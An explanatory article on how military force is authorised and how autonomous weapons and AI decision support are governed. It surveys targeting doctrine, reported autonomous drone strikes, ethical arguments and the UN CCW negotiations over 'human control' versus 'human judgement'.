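# Machine decisions and human commitments in the governance of military AI

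## How military force is authorised and where AI enters

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that once needed human perception or judgement, such as sorting surveillance images, listing possible targets or guiding a weapon to a vehicle. Its governance is the set of laws, policies and orders by which states try to limit it. Autonomous weapons are the most disputed part of the field. States have discussed them under a United Nations convention since 2013 but have not agreed on a treaty. Armed forces have meanwhile gone ahead without one. On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for a new command for autonomous and robotic systems, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*.

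An attack usually results from decisions by many people. By the time a gun crew fires, a government has approved the operation, lawyers have advised on it, and several levels of commanders have narrowed down what the crew may shoot at. Much of the argument over military AI is about which of these people decides what, and when.

### The chain of command

Authority to use force starts with political leaders. In the United States it runs from the president through the secretary of defense to the combatant commanders, most of whom are responsible for a region of the world. It then passes to the commander of a joint force (one that combines army, navy and air force units), to the commanders of its components, and finally to the unit that fires. Soldiers call this process command and control, which US Army doctrine defines as "the exercise of authority and direction by a properly designated commander"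 over forces with a mission to accomplish (U.S. Army, *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine*).

Orders tell a unit what to do on a given occasion. Rules of engagement are a force's standing orders on when, where and against whom it may use force, whatever its particular orders. Governments can use them to forbid attacks that the law would allow. NATO's no-strike list works in a similar way. The North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political body, decides what goes on the list, sometimes because the law protects an object and sometimes for reasons of policy alone. Germany entered a formal reservation in NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (2016), stating that an attack on a listed object does not always break the law, since policy may be the only reason for the listing.

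Orders and rules cannot cover every situation, so a commander also states an intent, meaning the purpose of the operation and the result it should achieve. Suppose a company has orders to take a bridge so that a convoy can cross a river by nightfall. If the bridge has already been destroyed, the company cannot carry out the order, but its captain knows from the intent to look for a ford.

Most Western armies favour mission command, under which superiors tell subordinates what to achieve and let them decide how. The idea goes back to the Prussian reforms of the 19th century. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* attributes it to technology, which had let armies move so far and so fast that one headquarters could no longer direct a battle. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and strategist, compared the arrangement to a contract in which the subordinate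 agrees to serve the superior's intent and the superior agrees to give the subordinate wide freedom in carrying it out.

How much freedom that means is disputed. NATO's formula is "centralised, clear intent with decentralised execution". The same essay objects that people easily read this as delegating only execution. That would make the concept empty, because the lower ranks do the executing even under Russia's tightly directive style of command. The essay argues that only the intent should stay at the top, and that subordinates should decide as well as act. Practice also falls short of the manuals. According to the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*, General Townsend, then head of the Army's training command, conceded that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere".

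### The targeting cycle

Choosing what to attack has a procedure of its own. Targeting, in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), is the process of selecting and prioritising targets and matching the right response to them. American staffs work through it in six phases, some of which may overlap:

1. The joint force commander sets objectives and guidance. The guidance covers priorities, criteria for identifying targets, the actions that forces may take against them, and who else may approve a target.
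2. Staffs study the adversary's systems, such as a fuel network, and develop and rank targets within them.
3. Analysts compare the available weapons and other means with the vulnerable elements of each target.
4. Commanders decide, and assign forces to the targets.
5. Units plan their missions in detail and carry them out.
6. Staffs assess the results, which feed into the next round.

Mission command also applies to targeting. In a paper on joint fires, the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise commanders to give guidance and let subordinates develop the targets.

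The full cycle suits deliberate targeting, in which planners know that a target exists and schedule an attack on it or keep one on call. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear during the current period of operations, usually 24 hours, or that nobody selected in time for it. The people involved follow a compressed sequence within the fifth phase: they detect a possible target (find), establish what and where it is (fix), keep sight of it (track), choose a means of attack and get it cleared (target), and fire (engage). Allies do not fully agree on when someone must have positively identified the target. In its reservation to the NATO doctrine, Italy insisted that identification belongs to the fifth phase only in dynamic targeting, at the "fix" step.

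Law applies throughout the authorisation process, and a military lawyer (the staff judge advocate in American forces) advises the commander on international law and on how to read the rules of engagement. Three duties of international humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, matter most for targeting. Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality is the duty to refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution is the duty to take all feasible steps to verify targets and spare civilians, and to call off an attack once it becomes clear that it would breach either of the other duties.

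### Where AI enters

AI can come in at almost any of these points. In intelligence analysis, drones, satellites and other sensors deliver more data than analysts can look through, so software filters it, flags anomalies and merges reports from different sources into one picture. The results inform every later step. In target development, software can propose targets by ranking objects or people that fit certain criteria, and someone on the staff decides whether to take up the proposal. In planning, simulations compare courses of action and estimate their risks. In the fifth phase, software on board a munition can find a target and guide the munition into it.

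The 2018 edition of the American doctrine already had an appendix on automation in targeting, and Israel's Harpy drone, which homes in on enemy radars and destroys them, dates from the early 1990s. The ambition has since grown. Bloomberg News reporters have read a revision of the doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 but has not released. According to their account, published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the drafters describe current practice as humans initiating actions, and they look ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing whatever tool they use. Asked for comment, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both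 accounts may be accurate, since the official was speaking of the present and the drafters largely of the future, but outsiders can't check them against the text.

A decision-support system gives people information, predictions or recommended actions but does not itself apply force. An autonomous weapon does apply force, and the Pentagon defines it as a weapon system that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) notes that the definition includes systems that an operator supervises and can override, provided they can select and engage targets without further input. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) found the wording almost unchanged from 2012, except that "human"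 no longer appears before "operator".

A semi-autonomous weapon falls between the two. It engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An example is a missile that steers itself into the tank its operator selected. The American distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons therefore depends on who selects the target, not on how much of the flying or steering the software does.

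These categories come from the Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which requires designers to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Some supervised systems are exempt, including those that engage objects such as incoming missiles to defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks. Australia also does some of its checks early, and has committed to legal reviews of all new weapons so that they operate within "acceptable systems of control", according to *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence* (Devitt and Copeland, 2021).

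The American directive does not apply to autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so a program that only recommends targets seems to fall outside it, even if a commander follows every recommendation. The company Scale AI promotes what it calls agentic warfare, in which AI agents would plan, test and carry out multi-step actions alongside human staff. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* finds it unclear where such agents fit in the Pentagon's categories. In June 2026 the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, so those categories may change.

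*The Autonomous Conductor*, an essay on AI and command from the Canadian peace organisation Project Ploughshares, argues that decision support deserves as much attention as weapons. Software that narrows the options a commander sees, or puts some targets ahead of others, affects the outcome even though a human gives the order.

### In, on and out of the loop

The human role is usually described in terms of a loop, the cycle of sensing, choosing and acting. With a human in the loop, the system may find and track a target, but it does not fire until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it goes ahead unless a person watching stops it. With a human out of the loop, nobody takes part once the system is running, either because no one is watching or because no one can reach it. Just Security roughly equates "in the loop" with what the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous weapons, and "on the loop"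 with what it calls operator-supervised autonomous weapons.

A weapon's place on this scale depends on how people use it as well as on its design. Anduril, an American defence company, makes a drone called the Altius that can carry out an entire mission by itself. The company has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but in a 2023 interview its chief executive said that the operator still had to make the final decision on each target, which would put the human in the loop. A change in procedure could thus move the same hardware from one class to the other.

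The setting can also change during a mission if radio links fail or enemies jam them. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive, since replaced, required that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms not select and engage any target after losing communications unless an authorised operator had already selected it. Such a rule cannot work for a weapon meant to select targets by itself, because no operator selects them beforehand.

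### A drone attack as an example

In a hypothetical case, a brigade commander orders the launch of armed drones against self-propelled artillery (heavy guns mounted on vehicles). The drones may search an area of 4 by 6 kilometres for 40 minutes. At launch, nobody knows which guns, if any, they will find. Onboard image-recognition software selects the target by comparing camera images with patterns it has learned. The commander can recall the drones while the radio link works. Once the enemy jams the link, the commander can no longer recall them, and they keep searching and attacking within the area until the 40 minutes are over.

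The commander has chosen a type of target, a place and a period, but no one in the brigade chooses a particular vehicle. The commander's choices fall within rules of engagement set higher up, and other officials cleared the weapon for use. The software runs the targeting cycle from "find" to "engage" on its own. If the brigade were American, the drones would count as autonomous weapons, with a human on the loop until the jamming starts and out of the loop afterwards. They would also have to complete their attacks within a timeframe and an area consistent with the commander's intentions. If they could not, they would have to stop or ask the operator for further input, and only stopping is possible once jamming cuts the link.

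A small change in the order would make the weapon harder to classify. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm against a specific formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The weapon looked semi-autonomous at launch because a human had selected a specific group, but it is uncertain whether the swarm is now allowed to hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to that group.

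The legal duties fall on people, who in the artillery case have to meet them mostly in advance. Distinction requires the commander to have good grounds to trust that the software can tell a self-propelled gun from, say, a large farm vehicle. Proportionality requires someone to estimate the likely civilian presence across 24 square kilometres for the whole 40 minutes, without knowing where a strike will land. Precaution includes calling the drones back if a column of refugees enters the area, which is possible only while the link works.

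There are two broad views of what governance should do about attacks like this one, neither with a settled name in the literature. On the decision view, the main problem is that machines are taking over decisions on force from humans. Its supporters, including Human Rights Watch, want binding rules that keep people in control when a weapon selects and attacks a target. On the commitment view, the main problem is how people bind themselves and their forces in advance, and whether they can still revise those commitments. Its supporters would write rules for commitments like the brigade commander's order, covering who may give such an order, under what conditions it holds, and how someone can call it off.

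## The fear that machines will decide on force

Supporters of the decision view rarely set out their case as a formal argument, but their statements fit one with four steps:

1. Some systems select targets and attack them without a human.
2. Selecting a person to attack is a decision of moral and legal weight.
3. Only humans can make such a decision, or only humans may make it.
4. So a human must make it.

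The first three steps are premises and the fourth is the conclusion. Most of the dispute is over the third, which contains two different claims. One is that only humans *can* make the decision. This is a claim about the abilities of machines, and better software could refute it. The other is that only humans *may* make it, a moral claim that would stand even if the software were flawless.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of international humanitarian law, is the best-known holder of this view. In *We must decide what role we want human beings to play* (2021), its then president, Peter Maurer, said that the user of an autonomous weapon "does not choose the specific target" and that such weapons in effect replace human decisions about life and death with "sensor, software and machine processes". UN Secretary-General António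 Guterres has since 2018 called weapons that could target and attack people by themselves "morally repugnant and politically unacceptable", according to Human Rights Watch's *International Committee of the Red Cross Backs Killer Robot Ban* (2021). In August 2026 he and the ICRC's current president, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly appealed for a treaty, writing that the world is close to crossing "a moral red line: the autonomous targeting of humans by machines". In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and for rules on meaningful human control.

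The ICRC wants to ban two categories of autonomous weapon: those whose effects their operators cannot adequately predict, and those that directly target people, according to Laurent Gisel, who heads its weapons unit (Al-Monitor, 2026). It would regulate the rest, which could allow systems that shoot down missiles. Governments have not accepted these proposals. At a UN conference in November 2026, 128 states agreed only to work towards an accord by 2028 and left open whether it would be binding, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

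### Reports of autonomous killing

The first premise has been true for decades in a limited way. Warships carry defences that detect and shoot at incoming missiles while soldiers watch but do not approve each shot. Gisel gave this example in an AFP interview carried in Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*. He also cited antipersonnel mines, which explode without anyone choosing the victim.

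There is much less evidence of newer weapons that search for people and kill them without human supervision. In 2021 Human Rights Watch quoted a UN report that said a Turkish-made drone, the Kargu-2, had "hunted down and remotely engaged" fighters in Libya. That wording does not make clear whether an operator was directing the drone.

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist published an account of a drone test two years earlier near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the owner of a Ukrainian drone company, said that the drones flew in "Terminator Mode" and attacked whatever they found in a chosen area, with no video feed or other link to their operators, so nobody could watch what they attacked. "Everything it sees will be killed", he told the magazine, according to AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously.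 Time for New Rules*, reports that ten drones killed at least two combatants. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) is more careful and discusses what the test would mean "if confirmed". The account rests largely on the word of Kokhanovskyy, who has a commercial interest in drones, and his company has not repeated the test.

The second report is based partly on wreckage. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded near a filling station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men aged 41 and 48. Kramer (2026), reporting for The New York Times, says Ukrainian officials identified the drone. Investigators found an Nvidia chip and cameras but apparently no antenna for contacting an operator. Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded from this that the drone had guided itself, according to Homeland Security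 Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*.

The officials and specialists cited by The Insider say that operators had sent the drone to that particular filling station. Near the end of the flight, its software, reportedly trained to recognise propane tanks, selected the target by itself. The drone never reached the target because it failed to get round a nearby building and blew up there.

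International bodies have been slow to accept either story. When Guterres and Spoljaric made their appeal on 25 August, a day after the Times report, UN Geneva's *Autonomous weapons controls* still described reports of fully autonomous drones in battle as "unconfirmed". A Reuters report from the same day, carried by The Straits Times as *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, said nobody was known to have used such weapons against human targets.

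If every detail from Zaporizhzhia is right, humans chose to attack a filling station in a city, the software selected a tank, and a navigation failure killed three bystanders whom the software had not selected. The strike is better evidence that these weapons are hard to predict than that machines are choosing whom to kill. The Bakhmut test, if it happened as Kokhanovskyy describes, is closer to a case of machines choosing whom to kill, because the drones attacked soldiers.

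### Dignity and the promise of fewer civilian deaths

The dignity argument supports the claim that only humans may decide. In Gisel's version, weapons that target people reduce them to data, which sensors capture and algorithms analyse to determine who lives and who dies. On this view, killing this way is wrong because nobody has considered the victim as a person, and a lower error rate would not change that.

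One objection is that much human killing in war is no more considerate. A gunner who fires at a map reference never learns whom the shell will hit. Soldiers who do see their enemies sometimes kill out of fear or revenge. Supporters of autonomous weapons say that machines would spare civilians because they would be free of those emotions and would pick out targets more precisely, as Reuters' *Red Cross sounds alarm over use of 'killer robots' in future wars* reported in 2019. If they are right, leaving the decision to humans would lead to more civilian deaths, which the dignity of the people under attack would have to outweigh.

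Humans make grave mistakes. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon through a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was in one place, so he authorised his men to fire. It was the wrong place, and two Rangers were hurt. He thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome.

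Ramos nevertheless opposes letting software decide and wants it to inform the person who does. Yves Daccord, then the ICRC's director-general, gave a different reply to the claim about civilians, saying that when machines malfunction, it is unclear whom to hold responsible (philosophers call this the responsibility gap). Maurer's reply concerns scale. He imagined a weapon whose sensor responds to civilian buses because they are shaped like troop transports, so that it strikes every bus over a wide area. A frightened soldier may make the same mistake once or twice, but a software fault can recur wherever the software runs. A good average record could therefore hide a risk of rare, very large errors.

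To test the claim about civilians, researchers would have to compare autonomous and human-directed attacks under similar conditions, which unobserved drone tests do not allow. Those who object strictly on grounds of dignity do not need the comparison, but they have to accept that their principle may sometimes lead to more deaths. Supporters who rest their case on civilian protection do need it, because they would have to change sides if autonomous weapons protected civilians well enough.

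### Legal judgement, unpredictability and speed

According to the argument from legal judgement, machines cannot do what the law of armed conflict requires. Maurer asked how a weapon would spare injured soldiers if nobody is there to see that they are *hors de combat* (out of the fight and therefore protected). Gisel adds that a soldier may surrender or be wounded after someone activates the weapon but before it fires. Ramos gives the example of a child crouching by a road, who could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. He argues that soldiers interpret such a scene from behaviour and social cues, while software compares pixels with learned patterns.

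Sparrow and Henschke (2023) object in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* that the context often makes the judgement easy. In a particular area or battle, every enemy submarine, tank or fighter aircraft may be a lawful target, and they believe existing AI can tell these from civilian objects. Ramos himself concedes that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open sea.

The objection is sound for the cases it names, but they are all military vehicles. A man who drops his rifle gains protection at once, while a tank remains a military objective from one minute to the next. Gisel points out that even an object such as an enemy radar, the kind of target that the Harpy seeks, may stand on infrastructure that civilians also use. The argument from legal judgement is therefore strong against weapons that target people and against any use among civilians, but it gives little reason to require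 a human decision on each submarine.

Unpredictability is a problem even for a weapon that usually judges well. The ICRC (2026) warns that users of autonomous weapons will probably not know whom or what they will hit, or when and where. AI makes this worse. One reason is brittleness, a sharp loss of performance when a system meets conditions unlike those in its training data. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) give the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Another reason is that some systems keep learning after deployment. Developers can test a fixed model against known scenarios, but its certification loses much of its value once the model has changed. An enemy can also feed a learning system misleading data through camouflage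 or electronic deception.

Soldiers are unpredictable too, and armies deal with that through training and discipline. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose international standards for validating military AI as a technical counterpart, with stress tests in unfamiliar conditions and monitoring after deployment. They argue against a blanket rule requiring a human in the loop everywhere. The United States and Russia say that existing law is sufficient, and some lawyers add that commanders already answer for the weapons they deploy.

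Castellanos-Jankiewicz replies that once jamming cuts a drone's link behind enemy lines, nobody can verify what it saw or attacked, even afterwards. Testers can't learn from failures they never hear about, and a court would have trouble establishing what a commander could have foreseen. This is a good reason to keep unpredictable weapons out of places nobody can observe, but it does not show that a machine may never select a target. The criticism would not apply to a weapon that passed demanding tests and stayed within the tested conditions. The ICRC's separate ban on weapons that target people is meant to apply however predictable the weapon is.

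One argument is that machines may act too fast for people to restrain them. Maurer warned that a conflict may escalate if people have no time or means to switch a weapon off. Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine an armed system on a border that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. A human guard might make the same mistake, but could also hesitate or ask a superior, and crises sometimes end because someone does.

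Yet speed is also why navies let machines fire. A crew that had to approve every shot at a very fast missile might lose the ship. Gisel accepts this, and considers the risks relatively limited when the system is used on the high seas against missiles with identifiable signatures. But such a system responds to an attack already under way by destroying a missile, whereas a weapon that searches for targets could start an exchange that neither government wanted.

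Pressure to act quickly has spread well beyond missile defence. US Central Command claimed that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran in early 2026. AI-assisted systems helped them keep up that pace, according to Homeland Security Newswire. In such a campaign, people can formally make every decision and still have little time to consider each one.

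### Machines that command people

A rule that a human must pull the trigger still allows a human to pull it on a machine's orders. Sparrow and Henschke expect that arrangement to become common. Paul Scharre, a writer on autonomous weapons, popularised the term "centaur warfighting" for teams in which people direct machines, after the mythical creature with a human head and a horse's body. He modelled the idea on an American gun system that can shoot down rockets and mortar rounds by itself, but that doctrine allows to fire only after a person authorises the target. In response, Sparrow and Henschke use the minotaur, which has a bull's head and a human body, to describe teams in which AI gives the instructions and people carry them out.

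Their first reason is technical. AI has advanced faster at cognitive tasks than robots have at moving through mud and rubble, clearing buildings or loading weapons, so it will be easier to replace the officer who sets priorities than the soldier who enters the house. In Amazon's warehouses, for example, software already decides where goods are stored and tells workers what to fetch and where to find it, and the workers could not find the goods without it.

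The second reason is moral. Sparrow and Henschke argue that as operations get faster, shifting some command functions to AI will help prevent friendly fire and keep soldiers alive, so there will often be an ethical case for putting people under a machine's direction. The argument is about protecting one's own side, and it depends on the software being reliable in battle. The warehouse comparison does not establish that reliability, since nobody in a warehouse is trying to deceive the system.

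James Johnson, who writes on AI and strategy, extends this worry to governments. In an essay for the European Leadership Network, he describes the "AI commander" problem, in which armed forces automate the whole decision loop and AI becomes in effect a strategic actor, whether or not anybody intended it. His example is a fictional war over Taiwan in 2027. Chinese drones lose contact with their headquarters and, without human input, order an attack that disables an American aircraft carrier. The Pentagon authorises a bomber strike on a Chinese naval base, and software aboard the bomber chooses the weapons and timing for targets on a pre-approved list. China then attacks US bases in Japan and Guam and sets off a nuclear explosion at high altitude off Hawaii.

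The scenario is fiction, so it cannot show how likely such a war is. It is more useful for showing what the machine contributed. Governments give the later and larger orders, but they are reacting to an attack that no person on the Chinese side had approved. Earlier, though, somebody had sent out drones that were allowed to attack when out of contact.

Johnson writes that optimists expect computers to bring precision and reliability and to make up for human weaknesses in combat. He replies that machines cannot reliably support human command decisions, let alone replace them, and that coding ethics into software only obscures who is responsible. He finds the argument from machines' lack of feeling too simple and does not rely on it. He notes that drone pilots often form emotional bonds with the people they target, contrary to the expectation that remote killing would feel like a video game.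 He would limit the authority of AI systems and have human operators approve critical decisions, though he doubts that anyone can avoid the problem completely.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose a firmer rule, a categorical ban on AI systems that issue battlefield commands to human soldiers. Generative models produce false information, their performance drifts over time, and enemies can manipulate them. People also tend to trust such systems too much, especially when the output sounds fluent and authoritative. In a chain of command, they argue, that trust could suppress dissent and make it unclear who is accountable.

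The paper proposes testing weapons that select targets but banning software that gives orders, because it treats command as among the most consequential and context-sensitive parts of war and finds little demonstrated benefit in automating it. Sparrow and Henschke would dispute that there is little benefit, because they expect fewer deaths from friendly fire. Like the Pentagon's directive, the ban would probably not cover software that only makes recommendations.

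### What people in nine countries accept

In their appeals, the UN and the ICRC assume that people will recoil from machines that kill. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) tested how far that reaction extends. The researchers registered their design in advance, and in January 2026 Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people online for them, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

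Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three did not involve lethal force: finding enemy supply routes in satellite images, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The other three were identifying potential targets for air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and operating a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

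The last of these received the least support in every country, as the decision view would predict. But its average fell below 4, the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale, only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. (The paper incorrectly gives the midpoint as 3.5 in one place.) Support for the non-lethal uses was higher everywhere, and the gap was wider in the European samples than in China and Taiwan.

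The researchers then asked which attitudes went with support for the six uses taken together. They used a regression, which estimates the link with each attitude while holding the others constant:

| Attitude | Change in support per one-point rise | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI benefits society | +0.45 | 0.43 to 0.47 |
| Military force is legitimate or necessary | +0.17 | 0.15 to 0.19 |
| AI is risky for society | +0.10 | 0.08 to 0.12 |
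| Machines must never decide on life and death | −0.01 | −0.03 to 0.01 |

The principled objection measured in the last row is close to the third premise, and it made no detectable difference for military AI as a whole. The researchers then looked only at the fully autonomous lethal system, in an analysis they had not preregistered. There the objection did matter (standardised coefficient −0.17), but the perceived benefits of AI mattered much more (0.74). People who reject lethal autonomy on principle seem to object to that use rather than to military AI in general.

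Jungherr and colleagues had expected the figure for risk to be negative, but it was positive. Some respondents may want their own army to have AI because they fear the technology, but a survey taken at a single point in time cannot confirm this.

An earlier Ipsos poll, which Human Rights Watch and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots published in 2019, found more resistance. Six in ten of the 18,795 respondents in 26 countries opposed developing fully autonomous lethal weapons. The two results are hard to compare because the countries and questions differ. The 2026 survey described a defensive system that destroys "enemy units", and a weapon sent to hunt individual people would probably have received less support. That survey also did not include Ukraine, Russia or Israel.

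## Human control as the rule under negotiation

A treaty to keep humans in charge of attacks has to specify what those humans must do. In 2013 Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons law, proposed that people should have "meaningful human control" over each individual attack. Few governments would argue against control being meaningful, and the word let them put off deciding how much control was enough. Campaigners have since defined the phrase more fully. In September 2026 a delegate of Stop Killer Robots told a meeting in Geneva that users must understand how a system works and sufficiently limit its operation and effects, according to the UN transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). A commander can do both before launch, so even the campaigners' phrase does not necessarily require someone to approve every shot.

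### How the wording changed

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. They first met on autonomous weapons in 2014 and later set up a Group of Governmental Experts. In 2019 the group adopted eleven guiding principles, including the rule that people cannot delegate to machines the responsibility for obeying the law. Since 2024 its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, has kept a draft known as the rolling text. It lists elements of a possible "instrument", which could be a treaty or something weaker.

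The rolling text came to use "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead of "meaningful human control". "Context-appropriate" lets the amount and timing of control vary with the situation. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that In den Bosch asked delegates whether it also allowed people to exercise control indirectly, "for instance before the system autonomously selects and engages a target". If it does, the brigade commander's order sending drones to hunt for artillery is itself a form of human control. An earlier chair's summary leaned towards accepting indirect control, proposing that an operator or commander exercise judgement partly through constraints, according to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work*.

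*GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that in December 2025 the chair moved the phrase on human control from the part of the draft on existing law to the part on duties specific to autonomous weapons. The change was sensitive because opponents of a treaty say that existing law is enough. A UN transcript shows that Britain and at least one other delegation had preferred "context-appropriate human involvement". "Involvement" is a weaker requirement, since a person can be involved in an attack without being able to change its course.

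The experts finished their work in the first days of September 2026 with yet another formula, "control and human judgment". That week, Human Rights Watch had urged them to attach "human" to both words in its statement *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Greece also preferred the earlier order, but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control, according to its delegate's remarks in a UN transcript.

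### Why the United States prefers "judgement"

Judgement and control are different requirements, and a person can meet one without the other. Judging an attack means considering the facts and deciding whether it would be lawful, which a person can finish doing before launch. Controlling a weapon means being able to shape what it does, by confining it beforehand or stopping it later. An officer who studies an area carefully and then launches a drone that nobody can recall has exercised judgement, but has no further control over the drone. If an operator can switch a drone off but doesn't know what its sensors are detecting, the operator has some control but no basis for judgement.

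At the experts' meeting in March 2026, the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an analysis from the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy, traces this position to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American delegates argue that existing law already requires human judgement where it matters, in distinction, proportionality and precaution. They also argue that a fixed standard of control could hold back American forces against enemies who observe no such standard, and that too much focus on technical control over machines might obscure the accountability of commanders and operators.

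The delegates add that no single threshold suits every weapon. A system that defends against drones under heavy attack may need less human input in real time than a munition circling over a city. This is a good argument against requiring operators to steer every weapon by hand, but the term "context-appropriate" already allows for such differences, and Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text does not require constant direct control. The American wording, however, would avoid a duty to keep a weapon's effects within limits. An outsider can check whether a drone stayed inside its area much more easily than whether the officer who launched it judged in good faith.

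The American position has some support in the law of armed conflict, which judges commanders by the information they reasonably had at the time rather than by how the attack turned out. Accepting the word "control" also commits a government to little if it can define the word for itself. Russia calls human control an important element of compliance with the law but insists that each state choose the forms and methods of that control, according to the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the transcript of a preparatory meeting.

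### What the draft asks of people, and when

The 18 December 2025 version of the *Rolling text* (2025) from the GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A weapon that can do this meets the definition even if a human set the parameters of its targets, so the artillery-hunting drones would count.

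Some of the draft's clauses are prohibitions. States must not use an autonomous weapon that is inherently indiscriminate, or one whose effects in an attack they cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. The clause on human judgement and control is softer. It calls them "needed" and then lists measures by which states "should" ensure them:

| Subject | What states should ensure | When a person has to act |
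|---|---|---|
| Chain of command | A human assesses the legal obligations, especially the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets, with due regard for ethics | Not specified |
| Scale of the operation | Those responsible can anticipate and control the effects, including through limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Before launch |
| Mission parameters | The system cannot significantly change them without human intervention | Before launch, and again for any significant change |
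| Deactivation | People can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself | During the mission, or not at all if the weapon does it |
| Perimeter and targets | The weapon operates within a defined perimeter and only against military objects | Before launch |

No clause in the draft requires a human at the moment of attack, although the draft could have required an operator to approve each target even for weapons that can work alone. The deactivation clause comes closest, but its "and/or" wording allows a timer to replace a person. The limits on targets, time, place and number of attacks all apply to what people decide beforehand. In the commitment view's terms, the draft already regulates commitments, although it describes its subject as human control.

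The brigade commander's order would do fairly well under this list because it limits the type of target, the area and the time. It sets no maximum number of attacks, so the commander would probably have to add one. Even with the radio link jammed, the order might meet the deactivation measure if the drones disarm themselves when the time runs out. But the commander could not call them back if refugees entered the area.

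In a position paper, the ICRC (2026) proposes a stricter rule on this point. It calls for effective human supervision and timely intervention in addition to limits set in advance, and would confine autonomous weapons to situations without civilians or civilian objects. If the brigade expected jamming, it could hardly promise timely intervention, so it would probably have to choose another weapon or send the drones only where it could maintain a communications link.

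Article 36's *Key comments on the current CCW GGE 'rolling text' on autonomous weapons* describes an earlier draft that combined a positive obligation to ensure control with a linked prohibition. The December list contains only the obligation, worded as "should". Acheson reports that when the chair consulted observers in January 2026, one delegation wanted a ban on systems that do not allow meaningful or context-appropriate control. Others objected to the word "significantly" in the measure on mission parameters, since it appears to let a system make small changes to its own mission. Some also complained that the draft only recommends legal reviews, testing and training.

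### What states removed before September

By July 2026 the restriction to military objects had disappeared. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked the experts to restore it in a narrower form that would allow autonomous weapons to attack only military objectives *by nature*, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become targets only through their use, purpose or location. A bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be a lawful target then, but an ordinary bus by the afternoon, when the weapon arrives. A tank is much less likely to change status in that time, so the narrower rule suits a weapon that acts on a description written hours earlier.

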